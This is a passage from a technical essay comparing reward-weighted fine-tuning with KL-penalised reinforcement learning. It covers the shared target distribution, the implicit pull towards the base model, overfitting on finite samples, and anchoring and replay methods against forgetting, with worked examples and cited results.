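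The same lemma covers acceptance rules that depend on more than the reward. When generating molecules, Anil and colleagues accept one copy of each stable structure and discard duplicates. This raises the transformed reward of rare structures, so the rule helps counteract a loss of diversity.

Another advantage of rejection sampling for diffusion models is that it applies the exact KL penalty to finished images without computing the intractable divergence. The usual method penalises every denoising step, and those penalties add up only to an upper bound on that divergence. A second lemma extends the result to partly denoised images, which the method accepts or rejects by the reward of the finished image each one becomes. The accepted ones follow a KL-penalised optimum relative to the base model's distribution at that noise level.

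Both lemmas describe the accepted samples, which a fine-tuned network may reproduce only roughly.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

Bayes' theorem also multiplies a distribution by a factor and renormalises it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley) treats the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, which makes π* the posterior. With filtering, the evidence is that the output passed the filter. For example, if the filter rejects any chatbot output that contains swearing, the posterior is the base model conditioned on not swearing.

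They use this to argue that the KL term does more than restrain an otherwise sensible objective. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward perfectly records human preferences. In the four-output example, it would always produce D. With the penalty, the policy is trained to approximate a whole distribution instead of finding one best output. They also mention a method that approximates such a distribution without reinforcement learning and gets comparable results, and conclude that the KL-penalised version works because it matches the distribution. That seems right about the objective, but one method with comparable results is weak evidence about why training succeeds.

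The Bayesian view usefully separates two problems. The target may not describe what people want, for instance because the reward model has errors, or training may not reach the target. Reward weighting and KL-penalised reinforcement learning can share a target, in which case they share any flaws in it and can differ only in how closely training reaches it.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* notes that it does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π0) during reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Bai and colleagues found. The formula for π* partly explains this. When β is large, the gain in mean reward is about σ²/β, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base, and the divergence is about σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives a gain of about σ · √(2 · KL). In the four-output example, σ is 0.278, so this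 predicts gains of 0.17 at β = 0.5 and 0.50 at β = 0.1. The true gains are 0.18 and 0.50. (The second match is partly luck, since the approximation has no ceiling and the real gain can't exceed 0.565.) However, this derivation compares the optima for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues tracked policies during training.

### Two ways to miss the target

Training on the reward-weighted loss with exponential weights minimises KL(π*‖π), while KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*). Both divergences are zero at π*, so a fully flexible model with unlimited data reaches π* with either method. If the model can't represent π*, the two methods lead to different approximations of it.

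As with divergences from the base, the order of the arguments determines which mistakes are penalized most. KL(π*‖π) is large mainly when the policy rarely produces outputs that are common under the target, and KL(π‖π*) is large mainly when the policy produces outputs that are rare under the target.

Suppose a model writes stories set in Paris or Tokyo, with French or Japanese names for the characters. It can only choose the city and the names independently of each other, and the base model picks each at random. The reward is 1 if the names match the city and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.25.

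| Story | Base | Shared target π* | Best fit by reward weighting | Best fit by KL-penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, French names | 25% | 49.1% | 25% | 95.8% |
| Tokyo, Japanese names | 25% | 49.1% | 25% | 0.05% |
| Names don't match | 50% | 1.8% | 50% | 4.2% |
| Mean reward | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.958 |
| KL from the base, nats | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.18 |

Reward weighting has no effect here. In the target, half the stories are still set in Paris and half the characters still have French names. The model can match only these two proportions, and it already did before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning gets nearly all the reward by dropping one of the cities at random. The resulting model is almost twice as far from the base as the target is.

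In this example, reward weighting keeps the model closer to its base only because the model can't learn the task. Real language models choose each word based on the earlier ones, so they could easily match names to cities. They fit imperfectly because they share one set of parameters among millions of prompts and have only a few samples for each. The tendencies should be similar, but their size is much harder to predict.

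The direction of fit may also not be the main reason reinforcement learning often does better in practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, 2026) considers several explanations and finds most support for one that applies when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In that case, a simple reward model is easy to learn from preference data, and reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. This takes less data than searching among all policies. Reward weighting also uses a learned reward but applies it only to the samples it already has, so it should get only part of this benefit.

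### A lower bound on the expected reward

When the weight is the raw reward, the loss has a second connection to reinforcement learning. This connection is to the expected reward itself, with no KL penalty, and it shows where a pull towards the base comes from.

For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x, with equality only at x = 1. Let x(y) be the ratio π(y)/π0(y), which says how many times more likely the policy makes an output than the base does. The policy's expected reward is the average of x · r over the base model's outputs. If no reward is negative, the inequality gives

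Σ π(y) · r(y) ≥ Σ π0(y) · r(y) · [1 + log x(y)].

The right-hand side equals the base model's mean reward plus the amount by which training has reduced the loss. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the trained model's mean reward. In the four-output example, the loss falls from 0.656 to 0.573, so the bound rises from 0.435 to 0.518. The actual mean reward rises further, to 0.613.

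Le Roux (2016), in *Efficient iterative policy optimization*, proves a general version of the bound and traces this form of it back to Dayan and Hinton. The bound is attractive because it holds however far the policy moves. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) compares a similar bound with the linear approximation behind TRPO and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, on a task where an agent must cross four rooms to reach a goal. The linear approximation is a true lower bound only with an extra quadratic term. That term can be so large that the policy would barely move if the algorithms included it, so they optimise a looser objective.

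The guarantee applies to the loss averaged over everything the base might produce, so it doesn't cover a network that lowers its loss on a finite sample by memorising the sample. With exponential weights, the lower bound is on the average of exp(r/β), so a lower loss no longer guarantees a higher average reward.

The distance between the expected reward and the floor is

Σ π0(y) · r(y) · [x(y) − 1 − log x(y)].

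Minimising the reward-weighted loss is the same as maximising the expected reward minus an implicit penalty for leaving the base. The penalty is the gap between the expected reward and a lower bound on it. An output adds nothing to this gap when the policy gives it the same probability as the base did, and a rewarded output adds more as its probability moves away from that value in either direction. If the policy makes a rewarded output ten times as likely, its contribution to the expected reward grows tenfold, but its contribution to the lower bound grows only to 1 + log 10, or 3.3, times the original amount. If the policy makes the output a hundred times less likely, its contribution to the lower bound falls to −3.6 times the original amount. Reward weighting therefore discourages the policy from concentrating on one good output, and discourages it even more from dropping any output that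 earned a reward.

The penalty multiplies the bracket by the reward, so an output with no reward contributes nothing. After filtering, the policy can stop producing the failed outputs, or shift probability among them, without being penalized. It can also start producing worthless text the base never wrote and incur little penalty, as with output E earlier. This protects against drift much less than an explicit penalty on KL(π‖π0), which applies to every unfamiliar output regardless of its reward.

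If every output had the same reward c, the penalty would be exactly c · KL(π0‖π). When rewards differ, each can be split into the lowest reward plus a remainder, and the lowest reward then multiplies KL(π0‖π) over all outputs. The lowest reward in the four-output example is 0.2, so the loss implicitly contains the term 0.2 · KL(π0‖π). Adding 1 to every reward raises this coefficient to 1.2, which explains why most of the improvement disappeared when the weights were r + 1. With filtering, the coefficient is zero because the lowest weight is zero.

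Le Roux derived this hidden term and considered it a nuisance. He worked on online advertising at Criteo, where he could deploy a new bidding policy only every few hours or days but then collected around a billion samples, so each update needed to improve the policy substantially. If even one outcome had a negative reward, he had to add a constant to all the rewards to make the bound valid, which pulled the new policy towards the old one and slowed improvement. He solved this by using a different bound for negative rewards, which removed the need for the constant.

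*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also treats the pull as a drawback. It argues that training without negative examples pulls the policy toward the model that produced the samples, which limits how much the policy can improve before new samples are needed. A developer worried about drift may see the same pull as the method's main advantage.

### The first step and the steps after it

At the start of training, reward weighting and reinforcement learning update the model in the same direction. The direction that lowers the reward-weighted loss is the average of r · ∇ log π over samples from the base model π0. The policy gradient is the average of the same expression over samples from the policy π. These averages are equal as long as the policy is identical to the base. A KL penalty doesn't change the first step, because KL(π‖π0) is at its minimum when the models are identical, so its gradient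 is zero.

After that, the averages differ. The table shows how strongly each method raises or lowers an output's logit, the score from which a simple model calculates that output's probability. The weights are again the raw rewards.

| Output | Both methods, at the base | Reward weighting, at its target | Unpenalised policy gradient, at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.118 | 0 | −0.095 |
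| B | +0.020 | 0 | −0.039 |
| C | +0.070 | 0 | +0.089 |
| D | +0.028 | 0 | +0.045 |

At the reward-weighted target, the gradient of the reward-weighted loss is zero. The policy gradient there is still about as large as it was at the start, and it now acts against output B, whose reward is above the base model's average of 0.435 but below the new average of 0.613. Reward weighting gives each output a fixed weight, equal to its base probability times its reward. In reinforcement learning, an output is reinforced only while its reward exceeds the current average, which rises during training. Outputs that are reinforced also appear more often in the next batch, so they are reinforced more often. With no penalty, this continues until the policy produces only D. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, training would stop at the exponential target, which is very near the point in the table.

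The methods therefore can't be distinguished in short runs, because they follow almost the same path while every ratio π/π0 is close to 1. A small learning rate would keep a reinforcement learning run just as close to the base model.

### Tightening the bound loosens the anchor

If the bound is loose only because the policy has moved away from the base, moving the bound's reference point can tighten it. Qin and Springenberg (2025) apply this idea to filtered data in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. They first show that ordinary fine-tuning on examples that passed a test maximises the lower bound for a reward of 1 or 0. They then use a machine with two levers to illustrate the drawback of a loose bound.

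Suppose a game has two levers. The right lever always wins, the left lever wins half the time, and the base policy pulls each equally often. After the failures are filtered out, two thirds of the remaining examples are pulls of the right lever. The fine-tuned policy therefore pulls it two thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of its games, whereas always pulling it would win every game. Filtering removed the failures, which were the evidence against the left lever.

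Qin and Springenberg's remedy multiplies each example's loss by q/π0, where q is a slightly older copy of the policy. If q were the current policy, the gradient would be exactly the policy gradient, computed from old samples. As the policy comes to prefer the right lever, examples of pulling it gain weight, until the policy pulls it every time. They point out that the policy has collapsed onto one action, which happens to be the correct one. They clip or smooth the ratios to limit this, and say that the size of the ratios determines how far the policy can stray from the reference.

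Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned with this method on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning traces, scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is three problems. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%. A different model had written the traces and its probabilities were unavailable, so the starting model was used as a stand-in for the source of the data.

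*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) found smaller gains when it tested the method as a baseline for its own. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model trained on filtered samples averaged 31.86 over five benchmarks with the method, against 30.28 with ordinary fine-tuning. In separate tests, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some benchmarks.

The competing method, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the loss on each example by the example's current probability under the policy. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) show in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this also gives a tighter bound on the expected reward, but that it creates a feedback loop. Examples that are already likely under the policy get more weight and become likelier still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, the policy drifted far from the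 base in KL, and its average score on three medical tests fell from 31.4% to 29.2%.

They then added an explicit penalty on KL(π0‖π) with a coefficient of 0.05, and the average rose to 42.0%. The same kind of penalty didn't help ordinary supervised fine-tuning, whose score fell from 33.4% to 31.0%. This fits the idea that a loose bound already restrains the policy, and that a tighter bound needs an explicit penalty to replace that restraint. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the training data were worked examples from elsewhere, so the looser bound would have kept the policy close to those examples rather than to LLaMA.

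### VAR, a language-model method built on the shared target

Du and colleagues built their method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), on the optimum π*. They start from KL(π*‖π) and rewrite it as an average over the base model's outputs, which gives the loss

−Σ π0(y|x) · [ exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) ] · log π(y|x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes every prompt count equally. But Z(x) is hard to estimate because it is an average over all possible responses to the prompt, and usually only one response is available.

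Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the main method VAR is compared with, does not need to compute Z. It applies the rearrangement above, r = β · log(π*/π0) + β · log Z, to a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. The unknown β · log Z is the same for both, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO can therefore train the policy on pairs without a separate reward model.

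VAR instead estimates Z from the training batch, which typically has eight examples. For each prompt, it multiplies the base model's probability of each of the eight responses, given that prompt, by the exponential of the response's reward, and adds up the results. This includes the seven responses that answer other prompts. The weight of the prompt's own response is its result divided by the total.

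Unless the implementation rescales the probabilities, this estimate should make VAR close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. An answer about fuel tanks is extremely improbable as a reply to a question about history, because its probability is the product of perhaps a hundred token probabilities. Each prompt's own response should therefore account for nearly the whole total, whatever its reward, and its weight would be close to 1. This is compatible with the batch-size experiment, in which average benchmark scores were 67.5, 68.3 and 68.4 with batches of 2, 4 and 8.

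The training samples are also a problem, because the extra factor of base probability in VAR's weight is correct only if responses are drawn uniformly, as explained earlier. The training responses came from existing preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, which contains answers by many different language models. Even with an exact Z, the target would be the product of those models' distribution, the base model's distribution and the exponential of the reward. That isn't π*, and its distance from the base has no particular limit.

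The reported results are still good. The first comparison used prompts that test whether a chatbot is helpful and harmless. Starting from the pre-trained Llama 3.2 1B, VAR reached an average reward of 57.4 and DPO reached 45.7. When both started from a supervised fine-tuned version, the scores were 65.8 and 63.0. With the fine-tuned 3B model, DPO was slightly ahead, 69.0 to 68.5. The reward model that produced these scores also set VAR's training weights, so some of VAR's lead could come from over-optimising for that reward model. GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, also preferred VAR for most models, even though DPO's answers were about twice as long in one comparison and such judges tend to favour longer answers.

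The second comparison used general benchmarks and included A-LoL, which weights each response by its advantage and by a clipped ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's. For each prompt, VAR and A-LoL trained on the best of UltraFeedback's four responses, while DPO trained on the best and the worst.

| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | Average |
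|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.1 | 86.1 | 64.6 | 29.3 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 68.6 | 74.5 | 33.5 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| A-LoL | 68.6 | 65.0 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| VAR | 69.1 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 68.4 |

VAR had the best average and avoided the large drops in programming scores that the other two methods caused, but it still lost about 12 points on school maths. The results tables for both comparisons leave out ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same responses, so they can't show how much of VAR's advantage comes from the reward weights and how much from imitating responses that someone had already selected as the best.

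## Overfitting a fixed sample, and the terms added to prevent it

The formula for the target distribution assumes that the loss averages over everything the base model might produce. Real training sets are finite, and a large network can lower its loss on them in ways that move it far from both the target and the base model. Developers therefore often add a term to the loss to limit this movement. These terms differ in which prompts they cover and in whether they keep the model close to the base model or only to some data.

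### The minimum on a finite sample

With n samples, the loss is

−(1/n) · Σ wᵢ · log π(yᵢ|xᵢ).

For each prompt, the policy that minimises the weighted loss on a fixed sample gives every sampled output a probability proportional to the total weight of its copies, and gives all other outputs zero. In the four-output example, this does little harm with a thousand samples, because each output appears many times. With 20 samples, there is a 36% chance that D, the output with the highest reward, is missing, in which case a policy that fits the sample perfectly would never produce it.

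Almost every sample of a long text or an image is different. Suppose the training set has one 200-token answer for each prompt, and the base model gave each token a probability of about 60%. The whole answer then has a log-probability of about −102 under the base. The loss is lowest when the policy produces this answer every time, which makes KL(π‖π0) about 102 nats. The target of a filter that passes one sample in ten is only 2.3 nats from the base. With more answers per prompt, if the policy memorises M different ones and produces them equally often, the divergence falls by only log M, so a thousand answers would bring it down to about 95 nats.

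With one answer per prompt, the weights don't affect where the minimum is. A log-probability can't exceed zero, and a flexible enough policy can reach zero on every training prompt at once, so a mediocre answer with weight 0.2 ends up as firmly memorised as an excellent one with weight 1. The weights only make training raise the probability of some answers faster than others, so much depends on when training stops. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that small language models trained on unweighted data also overfit, with the loss on held-out text starting to rise after a certain number of passes through the data.

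The loss does not include prompts outside the training set, so two policies that agree on the training prompts have the same loss, even if one has kept all its other abilities and the other produces gibberish on every other prompt. Unlimited samples for the training prompts would not change this, because the limits on KL(q*‖π0) apply to each training prompt separately and do not cover other prompts. The policy's behaviour on those other prompts depends on how the network generalises, since the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts.

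### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make a small sample smaller still. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size n_eff equals n when all the weights are the same, and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. A weighted average over n samples is roughly as noisy as a plain average over n_eff of them. The table gives the approximate value for 1,000 samples in the four-output example.

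| Weight | Effective sample size | KL(q*‖π0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| r + 1 | 964 | 0.018 |
| r | 710 | 0.191 |
| exp(r/0.5) | 698 | 0.185 |
| 1 if r ≥ 0.9, else 0 | 200 | 1.609 |
| exp(r/0.1) | 164 | 1.611 |

The effective sample size falls as the target gets further from the base. One of the upper bounds on KL(q*‖π0) was log(1 + variance of w / Z²), which for a large sample equals log(n/n_eff), so a target k nats from the base leaves at most n · e⁻ᵏ effective samples. At 5 nats, 1,000 samples give an effective sample size of at most 7. A developer who tries to get a large improvement from one batch of samples therefore has very little data to learn it from.

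No value of n_eff rules out overfitting, because n_eff measures only the noise that the weights add. Overfitting also depends on the size of the network, the variety of the prompts and the number of passes through the data.

### Stable Diffusion and 27,528 labelled images

Lee and colleagues ran into this problem in one of the first uses of the method on a large image generator. They picked tasks on which Stable Diffusion v1.5 often failed. They wrote about 2,700 prompts, such as one asking for two blue dogs in the forest, by combining 25 kinds of object with nine colours, six numbers and eight backgrounds. Human labellers marked 70% of the model's images as good for colour prompts, but only 34% for prompts that asked for a specific number of objects.

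The reward network's inputs were numerical summaries of the image and the prompt from CLIP, an existing model that relates pictures to text. Besides predicting the labellers' marks, the network was trained to pick the original prompt out of a list that also contained altered versions (with a blue or green dog in place of a red one, for example). This second task made it more accurate on new prompts.

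They then fine-tuned the generator, leaving its text encoder unchanged, with the loss

−E_model[ r · log π(image|prompt) ] − β · E_pre[ log π(image|prompt) ].

The first average is the reward-weighted loss over images that Stable Diffusion generated, about 23,000 of them labelled and another 16,000 scored only by the reward network. The second average is the ordinary pre-training loss over 625,000 images from LAION, the web-scraped collection on which Stable Diffusion was originally trained. Lee and colleagues added the pre-training loss because they expected the generated images to be too uniform and the model to overfit them.

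They tested the ingredients by adding them one at a time. FID in the table is the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better).

| Model | FID | Mean reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| With unlabelled images added | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| With pre-training images added as well | 16.76 | 0.79 |

The unlabelled images improved both columns, as expected if the problem was overfitting. They came from the same generator and the same reward network scored them, so the main difference was that there were more of them. They removed 44% of the rise in FID, and the pre-training images removed about another third without changing the reward.

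However, FID measures drift only indirectly. It compares the model's images with real photographs (here from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes), so a model could move away from its base and still get a better FID. The pre-training term trains the generator on real images, which might lower FID by making its outputs look more like photographs. The table therefore can't show how much of the last improvement came from staying near Stable Diffusion.

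Human raters compared images from the final model and the original on 120 prompts, half of them about objects that were not in the labelled images. Nine people judged each pair of image sets. In half the comparisons, at least seven of them thought the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. The original did slightly better on image quality, where at least seven raters preferred it in 15% of comparisons and preferred the fine-tuned model in 10%. Lee and colleagues noticed oversaturated colours, duplicated objects and less variety among images for the same prompt in the fine-tuned model's output.

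Another comparison helps locate the cause. They had the original model generate 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest predicted reward. This improved the match with the prompt about as much as fine-tuning did, with no loss of quality. In direct comparisons, raters more often preferred the fine-tuned model's images for matching the prompt (20% to 10%) and the original model's selected images for quality (20% to 3%).

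Keeping the best four of 16 involves no training, so it samples from a reweighted base model without overfitting. If no scores tie, that distribution is about 1 nat from the base. The target of the reward-weighted loss should be nearer. On a prompt with a mean reward of 0.43 and a top reward of about 1, it can be at most 0.84 nats away. If the fine-tuned model had reached its target, its images should have looked at least as natural as the selected ones. The loss of quality therefore probably came from how the network fitted the sample rather than from the target distribution.

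Lee and colleagues expected KL-penalised reinforcement learning to produce better models, because it generates new samples during training and because the penalty might stop the model overfitting the reward function. They left this method for later because it needs a lot of tuning.

### Penalties computed on the training samples

The pre-training term needs a large outside dataset, but *DPOK* derives two penalties that need only the base model and its samples. Both start from adding γ · KL(π0‖π) to the reward-weighted loss.

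A reward that is the same for every output acts as a penalty on KL(π0‖π), as explained earlier. The first version therefore just adds γ to every reward, and the loss becomes

−Σ π0(y) · [ r(y) + γ ] · log π(y),

plus a constant. *DPOK* calls this version KL-D, because it uses only data from the pre-trained model.

The new target mixes the old target with the base model, whose share is γ/(Z + γ). At γ = 1 in the four-output example, this is the r + 1 target from earlier, which keeps 30% of the improvement with 9% of the divergence. This closely matches the rule that reward grows as the square root of KL. Exponential weights with a larger β would have given much the same result.

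KL-D puts extra weight on the outputs already in the sample. This evens out the weights and raises the effective size of 1,000 samples from 710 to 964. But KL-D has a serious weakness on a finite sample, because the loss it adds, −γ · log π averaged over the samples, is itself lowest when the policy has memorised them. With one sample per prompt, the penalty doesn't move the minimum of the total loss at all. The estimated KL(π0‖π) can keep falling during training while the true KL rises.

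The other version, KL-O, compares predictions instead. During training, a diffusion model sees an image with noise added and predicts the clean image. Let x be the clean sample, f the prediction of the model in training and f_pre the prediction of the pre-trained model. Apart from a scaling factor, the loss is

r · ‖x − f‖² + γ · ‖f_pre − f‖².

For a single noisy image, the minimum is at f = (r · x + γ · f_pre)/(r + γ). When r and γ are both 1, the minimum is halfway between the sample x and the pre-trained model's prediction f_pre. When the reward r is zero, the prediction stays at f_pre. With KL-D, the minimum is at x in both cases, however large γ is.

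The same idea works for language models, because the base model gives a probability for every possible next token at each position in a sampled text, and a penalty can compare the policy with all of them. If the weight and γ are both 1, the trained policy gives 80%, instead of 100%, to a sampled token that the base gave 60%. It would then reproduce the 200-token answer from earlier with probability 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

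With unlimited samples, the two penalties would be nearly equivalent, because the base model's prediction is the average of its samples. They differ in practice because a single sample is a poor estimate of that average. In *DPOK*'s experiments, KL-O also helped image quality more. Still, it constrains the policy only at points that occur in the training samples. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses new samples at each step, so it also constrains outputs the policy has only recently started producing.

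### Dynamic fine-tuning and its anchor

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) is a useful test of such a penalty because it weights each example by its current probability under the policy, and these weights become more uneven as training goes on. Suppose half of 1,000 examples start with a probability of 0.5 and half with 0.1, which gives an effective sample size of 692. If training raises the first half to 0.9 and leaves the second half at 0.1, the effective sample size falls to 610, and the second half has a ninth of the weight of the first.

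Whether that helps depends on why an example is improbable. If a model already knows how to solve maths problems, its improbable tokens may mostly be quirks of someone else's style, which are better ignored. But when the aim is to teach the model new facts, the improbable tokens are what it needs to learn. Zhu and colleagues found that DFT did well on maths and poorly on medicine, where the model drifted far from the base. When they added their penalty on KL(π0‖π) to DFT, a combination they call anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), the divergence stayed stable.

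The penalty compares next-token predictions at each position of the training examples, so it is KL-O in another setting. The table gives average accuracy on three medical tests for LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 31.4% before fine-tuning.

| Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, with penalty | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| 30,000 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 33.1 | 42.0 |
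| 100,000 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

The benefit of the anchor shrinks as the data grow. It adds 12.8 points to DFT with 10,000 examples, 8.9 with 30,000 and only 1.9 with 100,000, by which point DFT has overtaken ordinary fine-tuning even without the anchor. DFT's weakness on the smaller datasets therefore seems to come more from the finite sample than from its objective. The maths results don't follow this pattern, though. DFT and ASFT, which is DFT with the anchor, were within 1.5 points of each other with 10,000 and 30,000 examples, and ASFT was about four points ahead with 100,000.

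In the column for ordinary fine-tuning with the penalty, the models hardly differ from the base in accuracy, as if the penalty had stopped them from learning. But a penalty of the same size should restrain DFT even more, because DFT's weights are all below 1. The strength of the penalty therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two methods.

For a model that already had some medical knowledge, the anchor mainly kept the score from falling. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.3% before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 examples lowered that to 60.0% and DFT lowered it to 45.7%, while ASFT raised it to 65.9%.

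Zhu and colleagues also tried penalising KL(π‖π0) on the same examples, which did worse than penalising KL(π0‖π). They then replaced the KL term with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which ties the policy to the training examples instead of the base model and evidently does not work as well. On the medical tests it scored between 34% and 37%. On maths it was competitive at moderate strengths, but accuracy fell from 27.5% to 16.8% as they raised its coefficient from 0.01 to 10.

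The KL penalty requires keeping the base model in memory alongside the policy. In these experiments, that raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by 24%. Training only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA) avoids holding a second model, because switching those parameters off recovers the base model. This version used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5% on the medical tests.

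These scores all come from the kind of task the models trained on, so they show that drift can harm performance on that kind of task, but they don't measure forgetting. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study which abilities a model might lose.

### Replaying other data

A developer has to include other prompts in training to protect the model's abilities on them. Replay does this by mixing in general data from an earlier training stage. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a paper on when to introduce specialist data, calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

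Lee and colleagues' pre-training term is a form of replay, and the algebra for the target also shows what it does. On a prompt that occurs in both datasets, the new target is a mixture of q* and the distribution of the replayed data. On a prompt that occurs only in the replayed data, the target is that distribution alone. Few web images have captions about four wolves on the moon, so the term left the targets for most of the reward prompts alone. That may be why it improved FID without lowering the reward. (It also ties the model to the data, and not to the base model's own behaviour, which can differ from them.)

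*Forgetting in Language Models* tests this distinction between data and behaviour. Its main comparison uses a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of maths. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the maths but damaged the model's predictions on web text. Adding an ordinary next-token loss on web text removed most of the damage. Penalising KL(π0‖π) on the same text, which pushes the policy to match the base model's full next-token distribution, worked slightly better. LoRA led to less learning and more forgetting, although many people regard it as a gentle way to fine-tune.

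The difference was much larger for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chatbot whose pre-training data are not public. The task was to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and the measure of forgetting was accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. One source of replay text was the pre-training set of Olmo 3, a different family of models. Replaying this text almost eliminated forgetting when used with the KL penalty, but made forgetting worse than no replay when used with the next-token loss. According to the paper, the next-token loss forced the model to learn another new distribution, while the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay as they were.

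The other source of replay text was the chatbot itself. Given only the marker that starts every text, it generated passages resembling its pre-training data, such as the beginning of an academic paper or a Python program. These worked as well as real text under the KL penalty. This is convenient for reward-weighted fine-tuning because a developer can already sample from the base model. Unlike the samples used in the reward-weighted loss, these are generated without a specific prompt and have no reward.

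Replay cannot always prevent forgetting. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, had no spare capacity and could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. After only 20 tokens per parameter, the same model could learn Spanish while getting almost no worse at English. Many of today's small models train for so long that they may be closer to the heavily trained model. However, nearly all the experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* used very small models, and only the Verilog experiment reached a billion parameters.

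Replay can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million parameters on up to 4 billion tokens of web text and 4 million tokens from a target domain. They tuned the learning rate and the number of passes to make the version without replay a fair baseline. To match the loss that the best amount of replay achieved on held-out target text, training without replay would need 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times for maths and 1.09 times for code.

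They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two real tasks with little data. Replaying general instructions improved its accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, and replaying web text improved its answers to questions in Basque by 2%. The gain was largest where pre-training had contained little of the target domain. In the small models, the gain disappeared once they had moved 75% of the target data into pre-training.

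Here the replayed text was a substitute for the original pre-training data, and the ordinary next-token loss was good enough. This is consistent with the Verilog result, because Kotha and Liang measured the new task and *Forgetting in Language Models* measured the old ones. A better score on the new task is therefore not evidence that a model has kept its other abilities. For developers who also control pre-training, replay doesn't fully replace including specialist data at that stage. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports that early exposure to such data still helped at every level of replay it tried.

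### Anchors made of random tokens

Developers using replay must choose which old data to include without knowing in advance which abilities a training run will damage. Covering all of them would seem to require a sample of everything the model has learned, but Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CFA* that meaningless text can be used instead.

Content-free anchoring starts with a fixed set of sequences, each made of 2,048 tokens picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The base model's next-token predictions at every position are computed once and stored. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the policy's predictions at those positions close to the stored ones. Each token has a vector that represents it inside the model, and each prediction gives a probability-weighted average of these vectors. The penalty is the squared distance between the two averages rather than a KL divergence,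 so swapping a word for a near-synonym adds little to it. Positions where the base model's prediction was split between a few candidates count for more.

Kumar and colleagues tested it on three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take in both text and images. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on one of three tasks (navigation, questions from medical books, or visual puzzles) and measured forgetting on ten other benchmarks. They report the largest drop on any benchmark as well as the average, because gains on some benchmarks can hide large losses on others. In the worst case, a model that had reached 99.8% accuracy on the medical questions lost 67% of its score on a test of counting objects in pictures.

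With random anchors, the largest relative drop on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1% across the nine combinations of task and model size. Every other method tested on all nine lost at least 36% on some benchmark in at least one combination, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose worst drop was 36.0%. The penalty in those runs applied to prompts from the training task, and its coefficient was small, at most 0.01. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about using KL-penalised reinforcement learning as a standard of comparison, because an explicit penalty on the training prompts doesn't keep a model close to its base on other prompts either.

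Of the methods tested, supervised fine-tuning is the closest to reward weighting because both use the same kind of loss. On the medical task with the smallest model, the worst drop from supervised fine-tuning alone was 78.8%. Adding the random anchors reduced the worst drop to 9.1% and preserved most of the gain on the task. The anchor term depends only on the model's predictions on the random text, so a developer could add it to a reward-weighted loss too.

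Random anchors also did better than real ones, provided there were enough of them. Kumar and colleagues selected the real anchors from varied images and texts to cover five kinds of ability. With 320 anchors, the real ones protected the model better. With 640 the two were about equal, and with 1,280 the worst drop on the smallest navigation model was 3.5% for random anchors and 14.1% for real ones. On further benchmarks, the model with real anchors kept its skill at reading text in images, which the anchors covered, but lost much of its skill at interpreting diagrams, which they did not cover.

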